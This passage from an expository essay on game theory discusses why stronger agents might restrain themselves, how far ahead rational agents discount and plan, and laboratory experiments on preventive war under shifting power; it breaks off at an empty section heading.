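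The chain can also fail when nobody is sure of being the strongest. Suppose each civilisation knows what percentage of the others are weaker than it is, and next meets one of the others at random. Those in the top half have less than an even chance of meeting someone stronger, so they take. A civilisation stronger than 30% of the others has a 70% chance of meeting someone stronger, but this includes a 50% chance of meeting someone in the top half, who will take regardless. That leaves only a 20% chance of meeting someone stronger who might reward restraint, so sparing the weak is worth only 2 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4. Nobody in the bottom half gains by holding back, so restraint disappears there too. The argument therefore works only for civilisations that, however strong they become, still think they will probably meet someone stronger who has reason to reward them.

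### Generations that support the old

The economist Peter Hammond had already described a similar chain, made up of people, in his 1975 "pension game", which *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) summarises. People live for two periods, with an income when young and none when old, and they cannot save. Each young generation decides how much to give to the old, who will die before they can return the favour.

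For example, suppose that each person earns 10 when young and nothing when old, and that satisfaction in each period is the square root of consumption. Someone who consumes it all when young gets a lifetime satisfaction of √10, or about 3.2. Someone who gives away 4 when young and receives 4 when old gets √6 + √4, or about 4.4. A selfish young person will therefore support the old if the next generation will support only those who did so. The decline in this example is certain because everyone who lives long enough becomes old.

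Rangel uses a rule like the repaired one above, in which the young support an old generation in good standing and give nothing to one that failed in its duty. A generation that withholds support from an offender keeps its own good standing, so the punishment falls on the offender alone and then ends.

Rangel was mainly interested in gifts to later generations, such as education or a clean environment. If this were the only decision anyone made, a selfish generation would have no reason to pay for such gifts, because it would get nothing in return. But its successors also decide whether to pay its pension. If they pay only those who looked after the environment, even selfish people have reason to look after it. Likewise, a strong agent gains by treating the weak well only if someone it will later depend on makes their help conditional on that treatment. The helper also needs a motive. In the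 pension game, the young pay because they want pensions of their own, and a generation that knew it was the last to receive any income would keep it all.

Organisations whose members come and go have the same structure. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) showed that people with limited careers will cooperate more if the organisation goes on indefinitely. They can't all be kept cooperating to the end because, as Rangel notes, nothing can give a selfish person a reason to cooperate in the last period of life. Cremer found that it can make sense to give the hardest tasks to the youngest workers, who have the most time left to be rewarded. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved a folk theorem for such groups. If members live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them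 all.

Folk theorems of this kind depend on people knowing what happened before they arrived. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on this knowledge rule out support for the old in any equilibrium where people don't randomise. Rangel notes that this includes the case where each generation sees only what a fixed number of its predecessors did. Limited knowledge is a problem because the young can't tell whether a refusal to pay was an offence or a just punishment unless they know whether the previous generation was in good standing, which depends on how it treated the generation before, and so on back to the beginning. Bhaskar found that people who randomise can sustain transfers with very little information, but that these equilibria don't survive small random differences in people's preferences. Yoon (2001) proved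 in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* that cooperation also fails in certain other games if newcomers can see only recent history.

A country with a pension system has laws and public accounts to show who paid. Civilisations that meet as strangers would have no shared records, and one that had destroyed a weaker neighbour might also have destroyed the evidence.

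### Restraint without any reward

Some decision theorists think that an agent can have reason to spare the weak even if no one will ever find out. They start from what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that if two agents reason in the same way, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld applies this idea to hierarchies of power.

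In Oesterheld's "donation ladder", a long list of people receive the same letter. Each can take $2 or give $5 to the next person on the list. They can't communicate, they don't know their own positions, and they know they all think about such problems in similar ways. Nobody can reward the person before them, so ordinary reciprocity is impossible. But someone who decides to give has learned something about how people like them decide, so they should expect that the previous person probably gave too.

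To measure how similar they are, let r be the probability that the previous person gives if I give, minus the probability that they give if I don't. Giving is better if 5r is greater than 2, so r has to be above 0.4. If each person is 80% likely to make the same choice as the one before, r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they should give.

The same calculation works for the chain of civilisations. An agent loses 1 by sparing the weak and gains 2 by being spared, so restraint is worthwhile if 2qr is at least 1, where q is the chance of meeting someone stronger and r is the correlation between agents' decisions. With perfect correlation, q must be at least 50%, as before, and with r = 0.6 it must be at least 83%. Restraint doesn't depend on agents observing each other's past conduct. Universal selfishness is also easier to escape, because an agent that decides to abandon it has evidence that others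 are abandoning it too.

As before, giving breaks down when people know their positions. The first person on the ladder has no one above to receive from, so they do better by taking the $2. The second person knows this and takes the money too, and so does everyone after them. Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide from one another partly to avoid learning who is strongest. Agents could also avoid the problem by being "updateless", which means following the policy they would have chosen before learning their position. An updateless agent at the top would keep giving, even though it knows it loses by doing so.

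The strongest objection comes from causal decision theory, which holds that agents should consider only what their choices cause. On the ladder, nothing I do affects whether the previous person gave me $5. Taking the money leaves me $2 richer whatever they chose. Defenders of superrationality reply that people who reason this way end up with $2 each, while people who give end up with $5. Philosophers still disagree about which consideration should decide the matter.

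Even someone who accepts the theory may find little use for it in ordinary politics. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide. A much stronger agent may also think quite differently from a weaker one, which would make r small. And Oesterheld allows superrational agents to exclude those who don't cooperate superrationally, so the argument doesn't protect creatures too simple to follow it.

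### Hobbes, Buchanan and Tullock, and Rawls

Thomas Hobbes discussed a similar problem in *Leviathan* (1651). A character he calls the Foole thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever this pays. Hobbes considers the case where the other side has already done its part, so the Foole can't use fear of being cheated as an excuse. He replies that nobody can survive without allies, and that nobody will accept a known cheat as one. The Foole might get away with it if others fail to notice what he is, but he can't reasonably count on their mistakes, so breaking the agreement is unwise even if he happens to profit.

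Hobbes's reply depends on others finding out, as the chain of civilisations does, and also on the Foole needing allies. Hobbes thought everyone needs allies, because people are equal enough in strength that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. He accepted that this would not apply to someone with irresistible power, who could rule as he saw fit. His argument is therefore weakest for an agent that is far stronger than everyone else and expects to remain so.

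In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider a group choosing its rules before its members know who will benefit from them. They compare this to players settling the rules of a game before they start. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be in the majority or the minority has reason to choose rules they could tolerate in either position.

De Figueiredo's numbers can illustrate this. Suppose two parties know that one will govern 80% of the time and the other 20%, but not which will be which. If the governing party always overturns the other's policy, each can expect to average 0.5. A rule against overturning would give each 0.6, so both would vote for it. Once they learn their positions, the stronger party regrets its vote, because it would average 0.8 without the rule. Buchanan and Tullock can therefore explain why people who are uncertain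 about their future would agree to restraint, but something else, such as courts or a constitution that is hard to change, has to make the winners keep the agreement. They also saw that their reasoning has little relevance to a society already divided into fixed groups, one of which is clearly dominant, because that group knows from the start which rules it wants.

The philosopher John Rawls doubted that a truce based on self-interest could last, even if both sides had reason to accept it at first. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he calls such a truce a modus vivendi and compares it to a treaty that two states will keep only as long as it suits them both. His example is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to defend the true faith and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other because neither could win, and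 Rawls thought either side would have ended toleration if it had become dominant.

The two-party game supports his worry. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, parties with equal chances of governing can keep a truce, but it fails once one party's chance rises above 56%. A fairly small, lasting change in the electorate would be enough to end it. Patience helps only a little, since even the most patient party would stop holding back at a 60% chance of governing.

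Rawls's alternative is an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports toleration because of its own moral or religious beliefs. His test is whether a group would still support toleration after becoming strong enough to do without it. Groups that passed this test would hold back whether or not they expected to lose power, so their restraint would not be evidence that they were planning for decline.

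## How far ahead a rational agent should look, and whether real agents would

The models of war and restraint assume that agents discount the future by a constant factor δ per period and can solve the whole game backward from its end. Both assumptions matter more when a power shift is far away. A payoff 30 periods from now has a weight of about 0.04 (0.9³⁰) if δ = 0.9, and about 0.74 if δ = 0.99. Suppose a shift will make an agent lose one token in every period, starting 30 periods from now. To prevent this, the agent should give up at most 0.4 tokens today if δ = 0.9, and at most 74 if δ = 0.99.

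These figures also depend on how long a period is. A δ of 0.99 per month is about 0.89 per year. A government that seems patient from one month to the next may therefore give a shift 30 years away a weight of about 0.03.

### How much the future should count

Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and John Rawls all thought that rational people care equally about every part of their lives, a view philosophers call temporal neutrality. Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", and Ramsey called a bias towards the near "ethically indefensible". Rawls accepted temporal neutrality even though he rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism.

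In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) defends temporal neutrality with an argument about compensation. If I have a tooth filled today, I will enjoy the benefit myself, whereas if I suffer for a stranger's benefit, I may get nothing back. A person can therefore have reason to favour themselves over others without any reason to favour today over next year.

Neutrality still allows people to discount for uncertainty, as Sidgwick himself said. If a rivalry has a 1% chance each year of ending for unrelated reasons, a temporally neutral state should use a δ of 0.99. To justify a δ of 0.9, it would have to put that chance at 10%.

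David Hume saw nothing irrational in preferring "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". On his view, discounting the future is a preference like any other. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) showed how hard it is for a purely self-interested person to prove Hume wrong. He imagined a man called Proximus who knows all the facts and thinks clearly, but often postpones a pain even though this will make it worse. A self-interested critic could object that a pain hurts no less for coming later. Proximus can reply that a pain also hurts no less for being someone else's, yet self-interested people give other people's pain less weight than their own. He can then ask why he may not care about when he feels a pain if they can care about who feels it.

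Parfit added that nearly everyone cares about timing in some cases. Suppose you wake up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either you had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or you will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope they had already had the ten hours. A prisoner who can't escape torture this afternoon still dreads it more than torture that has finished, which counts against the neutralist reply that we ignore past pain because we can't change it.

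Someone who counts everybody's pain equally can still criticise Proximus, but the agents in models of power shifts can't make this criticism because they care only about their own payoffs.

Parfit also gave a positive reason for discounting in *Reasons and Persons*. He thought that my special reason to care about my future self depends partly on how many memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits connect us. These connections usually weaken with time, so he held that I can rationally care less about my distant future. Brink objects that an addict would then have less reason to recover, because recovery would change the addict's psychology so much. He adds that the later parts of a life belong to the same person as the earlier parts, however weakly they are connected.

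In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) argues that people who discount for Parfit's reason can be led into trades that leave them worse off. Some psychological connections fade in days and others last for decades, so the ones left after many years are mostly the durable ones. Suppose half of a person's connections each have a 50% chance of surviving any given year, and half have a 90% chance. About 70% of all the connections survive the first year, but about 90% of those left after ten years survive the eleventh. The person will therefore discount heavily over the coming year and only lightly over a distant one.

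In Ahmed's example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, when both days are still some way off, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday she values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day, 10 fewer than she started with.

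Alice could avoid this trap by using the same δ for every delay of the same length, as the agents in the game-theoretic models do. Many social scientists treat this as the standard of rational discounting. Callender challenges that standard in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, while Greene defends the neutralist's standard of no discounting in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*.

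Another of Parfit's examples concerns a power shift within one person. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in a few years, and he fears he will have lost his ideals by then. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. Like a governing party that insulates its policy against a successor, he is protecting his decision from his later self. Brink thinks a prudent person should give weight to future ideals as well as present ones, provided both are worth having. If so, caring equally about one's whole future can be a reason not to lock in today's policy.

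### When to stop looking ahead

Even a perfectly patient agent can have good reason not to plan far ahead, because forecasts get less accurate with distance. Suppose an agent that prepares for a power shift gains 10 tokens if its forecast is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. A forecast for the next period is right 90% of the time, but its advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a fifth with each further period. Acting on a forecast is then worth 8 tokens on average at one period's distance and only 1.07 at ten. If each forecast costs 1 token to make, the agent should look no more than ten periods ahead. Raising the stakes to 1,000 tokens extends this horizon only to 30 periods.

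Some forecasts stay accurate for longer. A president who can't run again, for example, knows years in advance when power will shift. An agent that stops looking ahead at some point will also find it hard to know what it is missing. The slowly declining state in the earlier example had to look four periods ahead to see that fighting was better than any possible peace, and nothing in the first three periods would have given it a reason to look further.

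Garcia (2004) proved that in games with discounting and bounded payoffs, the distant future has effectively no influence on the best early decisions. How distant that is depends on the discount factor δ. If an agent expects the same payoff in every period, the periods after the first thirty make up 4% of the total value at δ = 0.9 and 74% at δ = 0.99. Ignoring those periods therefore does little harm to an impatient agent but may do a great deal to a patient one.

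Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, models players who forecast only a fixed number of moves ahead, including their own. Each player chooses the action with the best average payoff over those moves. In a limited-foresight equilibrium, these forecasts are correct.

An example in Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, shows how limited foresight can lower a person's payoff. A person can stop and receive 1, or continue for 0. Continuing leads to a choice between receiving 2 and then losing at least a half, or receiving 0 and then having a chance to take 2. The best plan is to continue, accept 0 again and then take the 2. Suppose the person can forecast only one choice beyond the present one. They know from experience that if they continue, they will accept the 0, but they can't remember why. They can see that the last step yields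 either 2 or −1, but can't predict which they will choose. They therefore value that step at the average, one half, and stop to take the 1.

Longer foresight doesn't always help, because other players adapt to it. In another of Jehiel's examples, two players take turns moving, and each action stays in force until that player's next turn. The table gives their payoffs for each combination of actions.

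| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses U | 1 for player 1, 1 for player 2 | 2 for player 1, 2 for player 2 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 3 for player 1, 5 for player 2 | 1 for player 1, 6 for player 2 |

Player 2 can see one period ahead and is tempted to switch from L to R, which raises its payoff from 5 to 6. If player 1 thinks only of the present, it will respond to R by moving to U, which gives it 2 instead of 1. That would hurt player 2, so player 2 keeps to L and player 1 gets 3 in every period. If player 1 has perfect foresight, it will expect player 2 to return to L anyway and will stay at D, since staying gives it 1 + 3 and moving gives it 2 + 1. Player 2 takes advantage of this by alternating between L and R, and player 1's average payoff falls to 2. Foresight leaves player 1 worse off because it removes the threat of retaliation that kept player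 2 at L.

Looking further ahead can also make decisions worse. Jehiel describes work by the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal on programs that search a few moves ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and reason backwards from there. In some model games, deeper searches led to worse moves because the programs treated their estimates as exact, and reasoning backwards from them added new errors. Searching deeper helped only if the estimates became sufficiently more accurate nearer the end of the game. A government runs the same risk if it reasons backwards from a bad guess about the balance of power in 2050.

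### Leaders who leave before the shift arrives

Brink compares a person to a nation. A nation acts through deputies who are supposed to serve the whole nation's interests, and he thinks my present self can act for my whole life in the same way. But I will still be here to benefit from the sacrifices I make today, whereas a president who pays for a stronger army may have left office long before the country needs it.

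Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of staying in office each year and cares only about what happens before leaving. If the appropriate δ for the country is 0.99, the leader's own δ is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. A power shift 30 years away has a weight of about 0.001 for the leader, compared with 0.74 at the country's δ. If the leader cares a quarter as much about what happens to the country after leaving office as before, the weight rises to 0.19. For distant shifts, a leader's concern for what happens to the country after leaving office therefore matters far more than a slightly longer expected time in office.

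By contrast, politicians who expect to lose the next election face a shift in power soon, and most of them will live to see their rivals undo their work. A party can also outlast its leaders and reward those who protect its future, under the same conditions as in the pension game.

### Reasons to expect that agents will plan

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory can predict well even if nobody reasons as it assumes. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion, although he may never have studied them. States might similarly act as if they had solved the bargaining game. But the billiards player has practised thousands of shots and sees the result of each one immediately, while a government may face only one or two rising rivals in a generation. Friedman also judged theories by their predictions, so his argument is a reply to the complaint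 that backward induction is unrealistic, but not evidence that people behave as it predicts.

Competition could produce far-sighted agents by eliminating short-sighted ones. Friedman thought that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise their returns. But Jehiel's short-sighted player earned 3 per period and the far-sighted one earned 2, so competition would favour short sight in that game. Heller's *Three steps ahead* studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length in which players differ in how early they learn when it will end. If players can sometimes, but not always, observe each other's foresight, the population can settle into a stable mixture of players who look one step ahead and players who look three.

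Selection can also take a long time. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation eventually died out, as backward induction predicts, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. States seldom disappear, so selection among them is probably slower still. Elections remove leaders more often, but they favour leaders who please voters now, not necessarily those who prepare for a distant decline.

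Learning is a more plausible source of foresight when people face the same situation repeatedly. In Jehiel's *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (1998), each player starts with many possible rules for forecasting the next few moves and trusts a rule less whenever it fails. As mistakes become rare, play settles into a limited-foresight equilibrium, in which the short forecasts are correct but the players never learn to look further ahead. Experience can therefore make people very good at the part of a game they already think about without leading them to consider the rest. Agents also learn little from experience about a shift that takes 30 years, because they see the result of their choice only once in that time.

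Advisers and institutions can do some of the planning for a leader. An adviser who knows Powell's condition can work out in a few minutes what a busy minister would never calculate. But the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a rising rival has a 0.3 chance of winning now, fighting costs each side 0.05 per period, and δ is 0.95. If an adviser expects the rival's chance to rise by 0.10 and then stay there, peace could be worth as much as 13.35 to the declining side, compared with 13 for war. If the adviser expects a rise of 0.15 instead, peace is worth at most 12.4, which is less than war. An adviser therefore needs accurate estimates as well as correct reasoning, and the leader must want to follow the advice.

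### Planning against another planner

An agent who can reason backwards perfectly still needs to know whether its rival will do the same, as the centipede game shows. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can end the game or let it continue. The payoffs in a six-move version are as follows.

| Who ends the game | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
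| Ann, at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob, at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Ann, at move 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Bob, at move 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody | 8 | 7 |

At the last move, Bob does better by ending the game, which gives him 8 instead of 7. Ann should therefore end it at the fifth move, Bob at the fourth, and so on back to the first, where Ann ends it with only 2 for herself and 1 for Bob. But if Ann thinks the chance that Bob will continue at move 2 is more than one in three, she does better to continue at move 1 and end the game at move 3.

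Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players can see all previous moves. Common knowledge means that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, showed that players need to know only about the rationality of those who move later, including what those players know about the moves after theirs. But this chain of knowledge still has to be as long as the game.

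Ken Binmore objected that rational players needn't follow backward induction after someone has departed from it. If Ann continues at move 1, Bob has seen her do what the theory ruled out, so he may reasonably doubt that she will follow it at move 3. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) shows that Aumann's result for this game doesn't depend on what players would do after such a surprise. The result holds if, at the start, the players have common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at every move the game actually reaches. This answers the logical objection, but strangers may not have anything like common knowledge of each other's rationality.

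Even a small chance that its rival will be generous can lead a far-sighted player to keep the peace during a power shift, though it understands that a selfish rival would take everything. In the two-day token game, the declining player expects 11 tokens from fighting today and can get at most 10 today by accepting peace. Suppose it thinks there is a chance s that its rival will leave it 6 tokens tomorrow. Peace is then worth 10 + 6s, which is better than fighting if s is above one in six.

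Doubt about how an opponent will play can also lead selfish players to cooperate. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied a game in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets *a* (more than 1) and the other gets *b* (less than 0). One player thinks there is a small probability *q* that the other can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

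A selfish player whose rival has this doubt can benefit from imitating tit-for-tat. One unprovoked defection would reveal the truth, and both would then defect for the rest of the game, so the defector would gain at most a. By imitating tit-for-tat with n rounds left, the selfish player gets at least b in the present round and q(n − 2) + 3b − a afterwards. This is more than a whenever

n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

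With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, the selfish player keeps imitating tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain. In a 100-round game, that covers the first 28 rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. The maximum number of rounds with any defection doesn't grow with the length of the game, so defection becomes rare in very long games.

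Doubt about what the other player knows can be enough to sustain cooperation. If you know that I am selfish but I am not sure that you know, I may still imitate tit-for-tat, and you may pretend to be fooled because you benefit too. But if the only uncertainty is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation, both defect throughout. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible.

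Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* explains where the doubt might come from, using a model in which selfish players and genuine tit-for-tat players evolve together. It is less clear how far these results apply to power shifts, because a rising state may soon have nothing to fear from its rival. Its reputation will then give it a reason to keep its promises to the rival only if it needs others to trust it.

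### What each view predicts

The table lists what we should see if the size or date of a future power shift changes while present power and stakes stay fixed.

| Kind of agent | Behaviour before a power shift |
|---|---|
| Patient and able to solve the whole game | Responds even to a distant shift, including the first time it faces one |
| Impatient | Responds less to more distant shifts, even after someone explains the consequences |
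| Limited in foresight | Ignores shifts beyond its horizon until someone explains the consequences |
| Learning from experience | Responds little at first and more with repetition, but not in an unfamiliar situation |
| Shaped by competition | Responds most where poor planners quickly lose their place |
| Far-sighted but unsure of its rival | Responds more strongly when it knows that the rival is selfish and rational |
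| A leader who cares only about time in office | Responds only to shifts that will probably come before leaving |

Short-sighted players may also show restraint. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) found that limited foresight sometimes leads players to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

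## Laboratory tests: does a declining player strike early?

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had 72 students play Fearon's model of preventive war as a game for money. In each game a rising player offered a share of $1 to a declining player, who either accepted it or fought. A fight cost each side 20 cents, and the winner received $1 in that period and in every later one. The declining player's probability of winning a fight was 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 after that. At the end of each period the computer continued the game with probability δ, which was 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the other half.

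At δ = 0.7, fighting in the first period was worth an average of $2.13 to the declining player. Peace was worth at most $1.56, even if the rising player handed over the whole first dollar, so theory predicts a fight in every game. At δ = 0.3, fighting was worth only 80 cents. An offer of 73 cents was enough to prevent it, so theory predicts that the rising player will make this offer and nobody will fight.

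Each student played 11 opponents and then played all of them again. In the second set of games, declining players rejected 63% of first offers at δ = 0.7 and 51% at δ = 0.3. This difference is in the predicted direction but far smaller than the predicted gap between 100% and 0%. It is also statistically weak (p = 0.08, one-sided), and in the first set of games the rates were almost identical, at 54% and 55%.

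Some of the fighting at δ = 0.3 was consistent with theory, because rising players offered only 63 cents on average in the second set and a selfish declining player should reject anything below 73. The difference between δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.3 is clearer among offers of at least 70 cents, of which declining players rejected 61% and 35% respectively. There was already a gap in the first set (43% and 24%).

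The table helps show how far ahead these players were looking. It lists the smallest first offer, in cents, that a selfish declining player should accept, depending on how much of the game the player considers.

| What the declining player considers | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The present period only | 50 | 50 |
| All periods, but not the shift in power | 56 | 64 |
| The present period and the next one | 68 | 92 |
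| The whole game | 73 | No offer is enough |

Tingley notes that with these numbers, nobody should attack if the game can last at most two periods. At δ = 0.7, fighting in such a game would be worth 99 cents, and peace would be worth up to $1.07. The prediction that every offer will fail therefore depends on players looking beyond the second period.

Players could produce the gap that Tingley observed with less foresight than that. A player who looks one period ahead would reject an offer of 80 cents at δ = 0.7 and accept it at δ = 0.3. Only rejections of offers above 92 cents would be evidence of longer foresight, and the rates above combine those offers with offers of 70 and 80 cents. A player who ignored the shift in power would accept 70 cents in both conditions, so the gap at these higher offers is some evidence that players took the coming shift into account.

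### A gradual response

Abbink and colleagues (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2023) used the two-stage game described earlier, so players had to look only one stage ahead. In the baseline, fighting in the first stage was worth 11 tokens to the declining player, and its rival could offer only 10. Other versions changed the first-stage odds or the cost of fighting.

| Chance of winning in stage one | Cost of fighting | Value of fighting in stage one | Theory predicts | Fought in stage one | Fought when offered all 10 tokens |
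|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 15 | Fighting | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | Fighting | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |

The overall rate of fighting falls by about 15 percentage points from each row to the next. In theory, players should never fight when fighting is worth less than 10 tokens and always fight when it is worth more. These players seem to have fought more often the more fighting was worth, without treating 10 tokens as a sharp cutoff.

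Mistakes near that line also cost players very little. In the baseline, a declining player who accepted 10 tokens and got nothing in the second stage earned 1 token less than the average from fighting. A token was worth about three US cents, and few people would work hard to avoid losing that. The predicted jump is therefore a demanding standard, and players who didn't show it may still have had some grasp of the game.

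But the table isn't strong evidence of planning either. The winner of a first-stage fight took the tokens of both stages, so the players knew from the start that the prize was 20 tokens. A player who only compared a gamble for 20 tokens with an offer of 10 would make the right choice without thinking about the second stage, in which rising players offered almost nothing.

Players' responses to promises are more informative. When rising players could change their announced second-stage offer, its size had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. When the computer enforced the promise, declining players fought in 31.8% of cases if the two offers totaled at least 11 tokens, and in 59.8% if they totaled less. Players thus considered the second stage when the promise was binding and disregarded promises that a rival could break. They may have learned to do so from experience.

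Letting rising players make binding offers reduced early fighting only to 44.3%, although theory predicts no early fighting in this case. Part of the reason is that rising players often made poor offers. Their offers fell short of 11 tokens in 42.2% of cases and were more generous than necessary in others. They earned 3.6 tokens on average, about the same as the 3.7 they earned in the baseline, although theory predicts a change from losing 1 token to gaining 9. Declining players' average earnings rose from 10.2 tokens to 11.8.

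Two other versions kept the baseline's payoffs, so theory still predicts that every declining player will fight. When the players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round, early fighting fell from 56.6% to 28.9%. When the same two people played all 20 rounds in fixed roles, it fell to 37.4%. Rising players earned more than in the baseline, 6.4 tokens with messages and 5.6 with a fixed partner, and declining players still earned slightly more than 10 in both versions.

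Players who could talk often agreed on an even division, either 10 tokens followed by none or 5 in each stage. Declining players rejected 31.2% of first offers of 5 tokens when they could talk, compared with 66.1% in the baseline. Accepting 5 tokens makes sense only if the declining player trusts its rival to be generous later, so talking seems to have created some trust that the payoffs alone did not justify. With fixed partners, a pair that had fought in one round was 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next.

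### When the stronger player can change its offer

In *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), Quek pointed out that Tingley's experiment had no condition without a commitment problem, because both conditions included some chance of meeting a stronger rival in the next period. Quek designed a game in which the computer could remove the problem completely, and published the results in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015).

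Two players bargain over a prize of 10 points. In the first stage, the rising player says how much it wants, but no points change hands until the second stage. If the declining player fights at once, each side gets 3 points. If it waits and fights in the second stage, the rising player gets 5 and the declining player gets 1. With enforcement, the computer holds the rising player to its first demand, while without enforcement the rising player can demand more once it is stronger.

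Without enforcement, a declining player that looks ahead will expect to end up with about 1 point if it doesn't fight now, so it should fight and take 3 points. With enforcement, it can accept any first offer of 3 points or more. The two conditions have the same present odds, prize and coming shift in power, and differ only in what the rising player will be able to do later.

Quek had 70 students at Harvard play five rounds in each condition, with a new opponent each time. Games ended in a fight 59% of the time without enforcement and 20% with it. In the last three of these ten rounds, the rates were 65% and 6%. Quek also hid each side's cost of fighting from about half the players. Private information is Fearon's other main explanation for war, but it made almost no difference here. Players fought in 39% of games when the costs were hidden and 40% when they were known.

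The change in conditions is especially useful for separating foresight from learning. Quek removed enforcement from one group after five rounds with it, and fights rose from 4 in 18 games to 12 in 18 in the next round. These players had never seen a rival go back on an offer in this game, so they could not have learned from experience to expect it. In the other group, introducing enforcement cut fights from 10 in 16 games to 4 in 16.

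Declining players were right to be suspicious, because without enforcement, when they accepted the first offer, the rising player reduced it in the second stage 93% of the time. Most fights without enforcement (89%) took place in the first stage, before the rising player could reduce the offer. In five further rounds, Quek let the declining player fight without waiting for an offer, and games then ended in fights 73% of the time without enforcement and 8% with it.

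This is the best evidence in these experiments that people act on a coming loss of power, but the game spared them much of the planning. The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* reproduces the screens, which showed the declining player in capital letters whether its rival could change the offer. They also listed what each side would get from fighting now and from fighting in the next stage. Players only had to infer that a stronger rival would demand more. They didn't have to notice the shift in power or work out its size.

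### Fighting to gain a future advantage

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) examined a different link between fighting and future power. Their two players are equally strong, and neither will decline if they keep the peace. But a single victory removes the rival permanently, so a player may fight now to avoid an expensive rivalry later.

Each period has a prize of 100 points, and each player has to spend 30 points on arms. Players choose between settling and conflict only once, at the start of the game. If both settle, they split the prize and each keeps 20 points per period. If either chooses conflict, the fight destroys 30 points of the first prize and each player has an even chance of winning. The winner takes all of the prize from then on and no longer needs to arm.

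| Chance of another period | Value of settling | Average value of conflict | Players choosing conflict | Games ending in settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A selfish player who doesn't mind risk should choose conflict if the chance of another period is above one third. The 72 students at UCLA clearly chose conflict more often once another period was possible. About a third of their choices were peaceful, but settlement became rare because either player could start a fight alone.

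The size of the advantage mattered less. When the chance of another period rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the average gain from conflict rose from 15 points to 75, but the share choosing conflict barely changed. When there was no chance of another period, 27% of choices were still for conflict, even though it then meant an average loss of 15 points. Much of the fighting in experiments like these may therefore come from confusion or a taste for gambling.

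McBride and Skaperdas also fixed how much a fight destroys. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on their experiment, argues that cooperation is more likely if heavier arming makes a war more destructive.

Tingley's experiment and this one varied the chance that the game would continue, and players fought more when that chance was higher. Quek varied whether a rival could break a promise. Abbink and colleagues varied the present odds of winning, the cost of fighting and whether players could make binding offers.

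None of the four experiments changed only the future odds while holding the current odds fixed, so none fully meets the test for planning set out earlier. Tingley proposed that future work vary the size of the shift.

### Why the response is weaker than predicted

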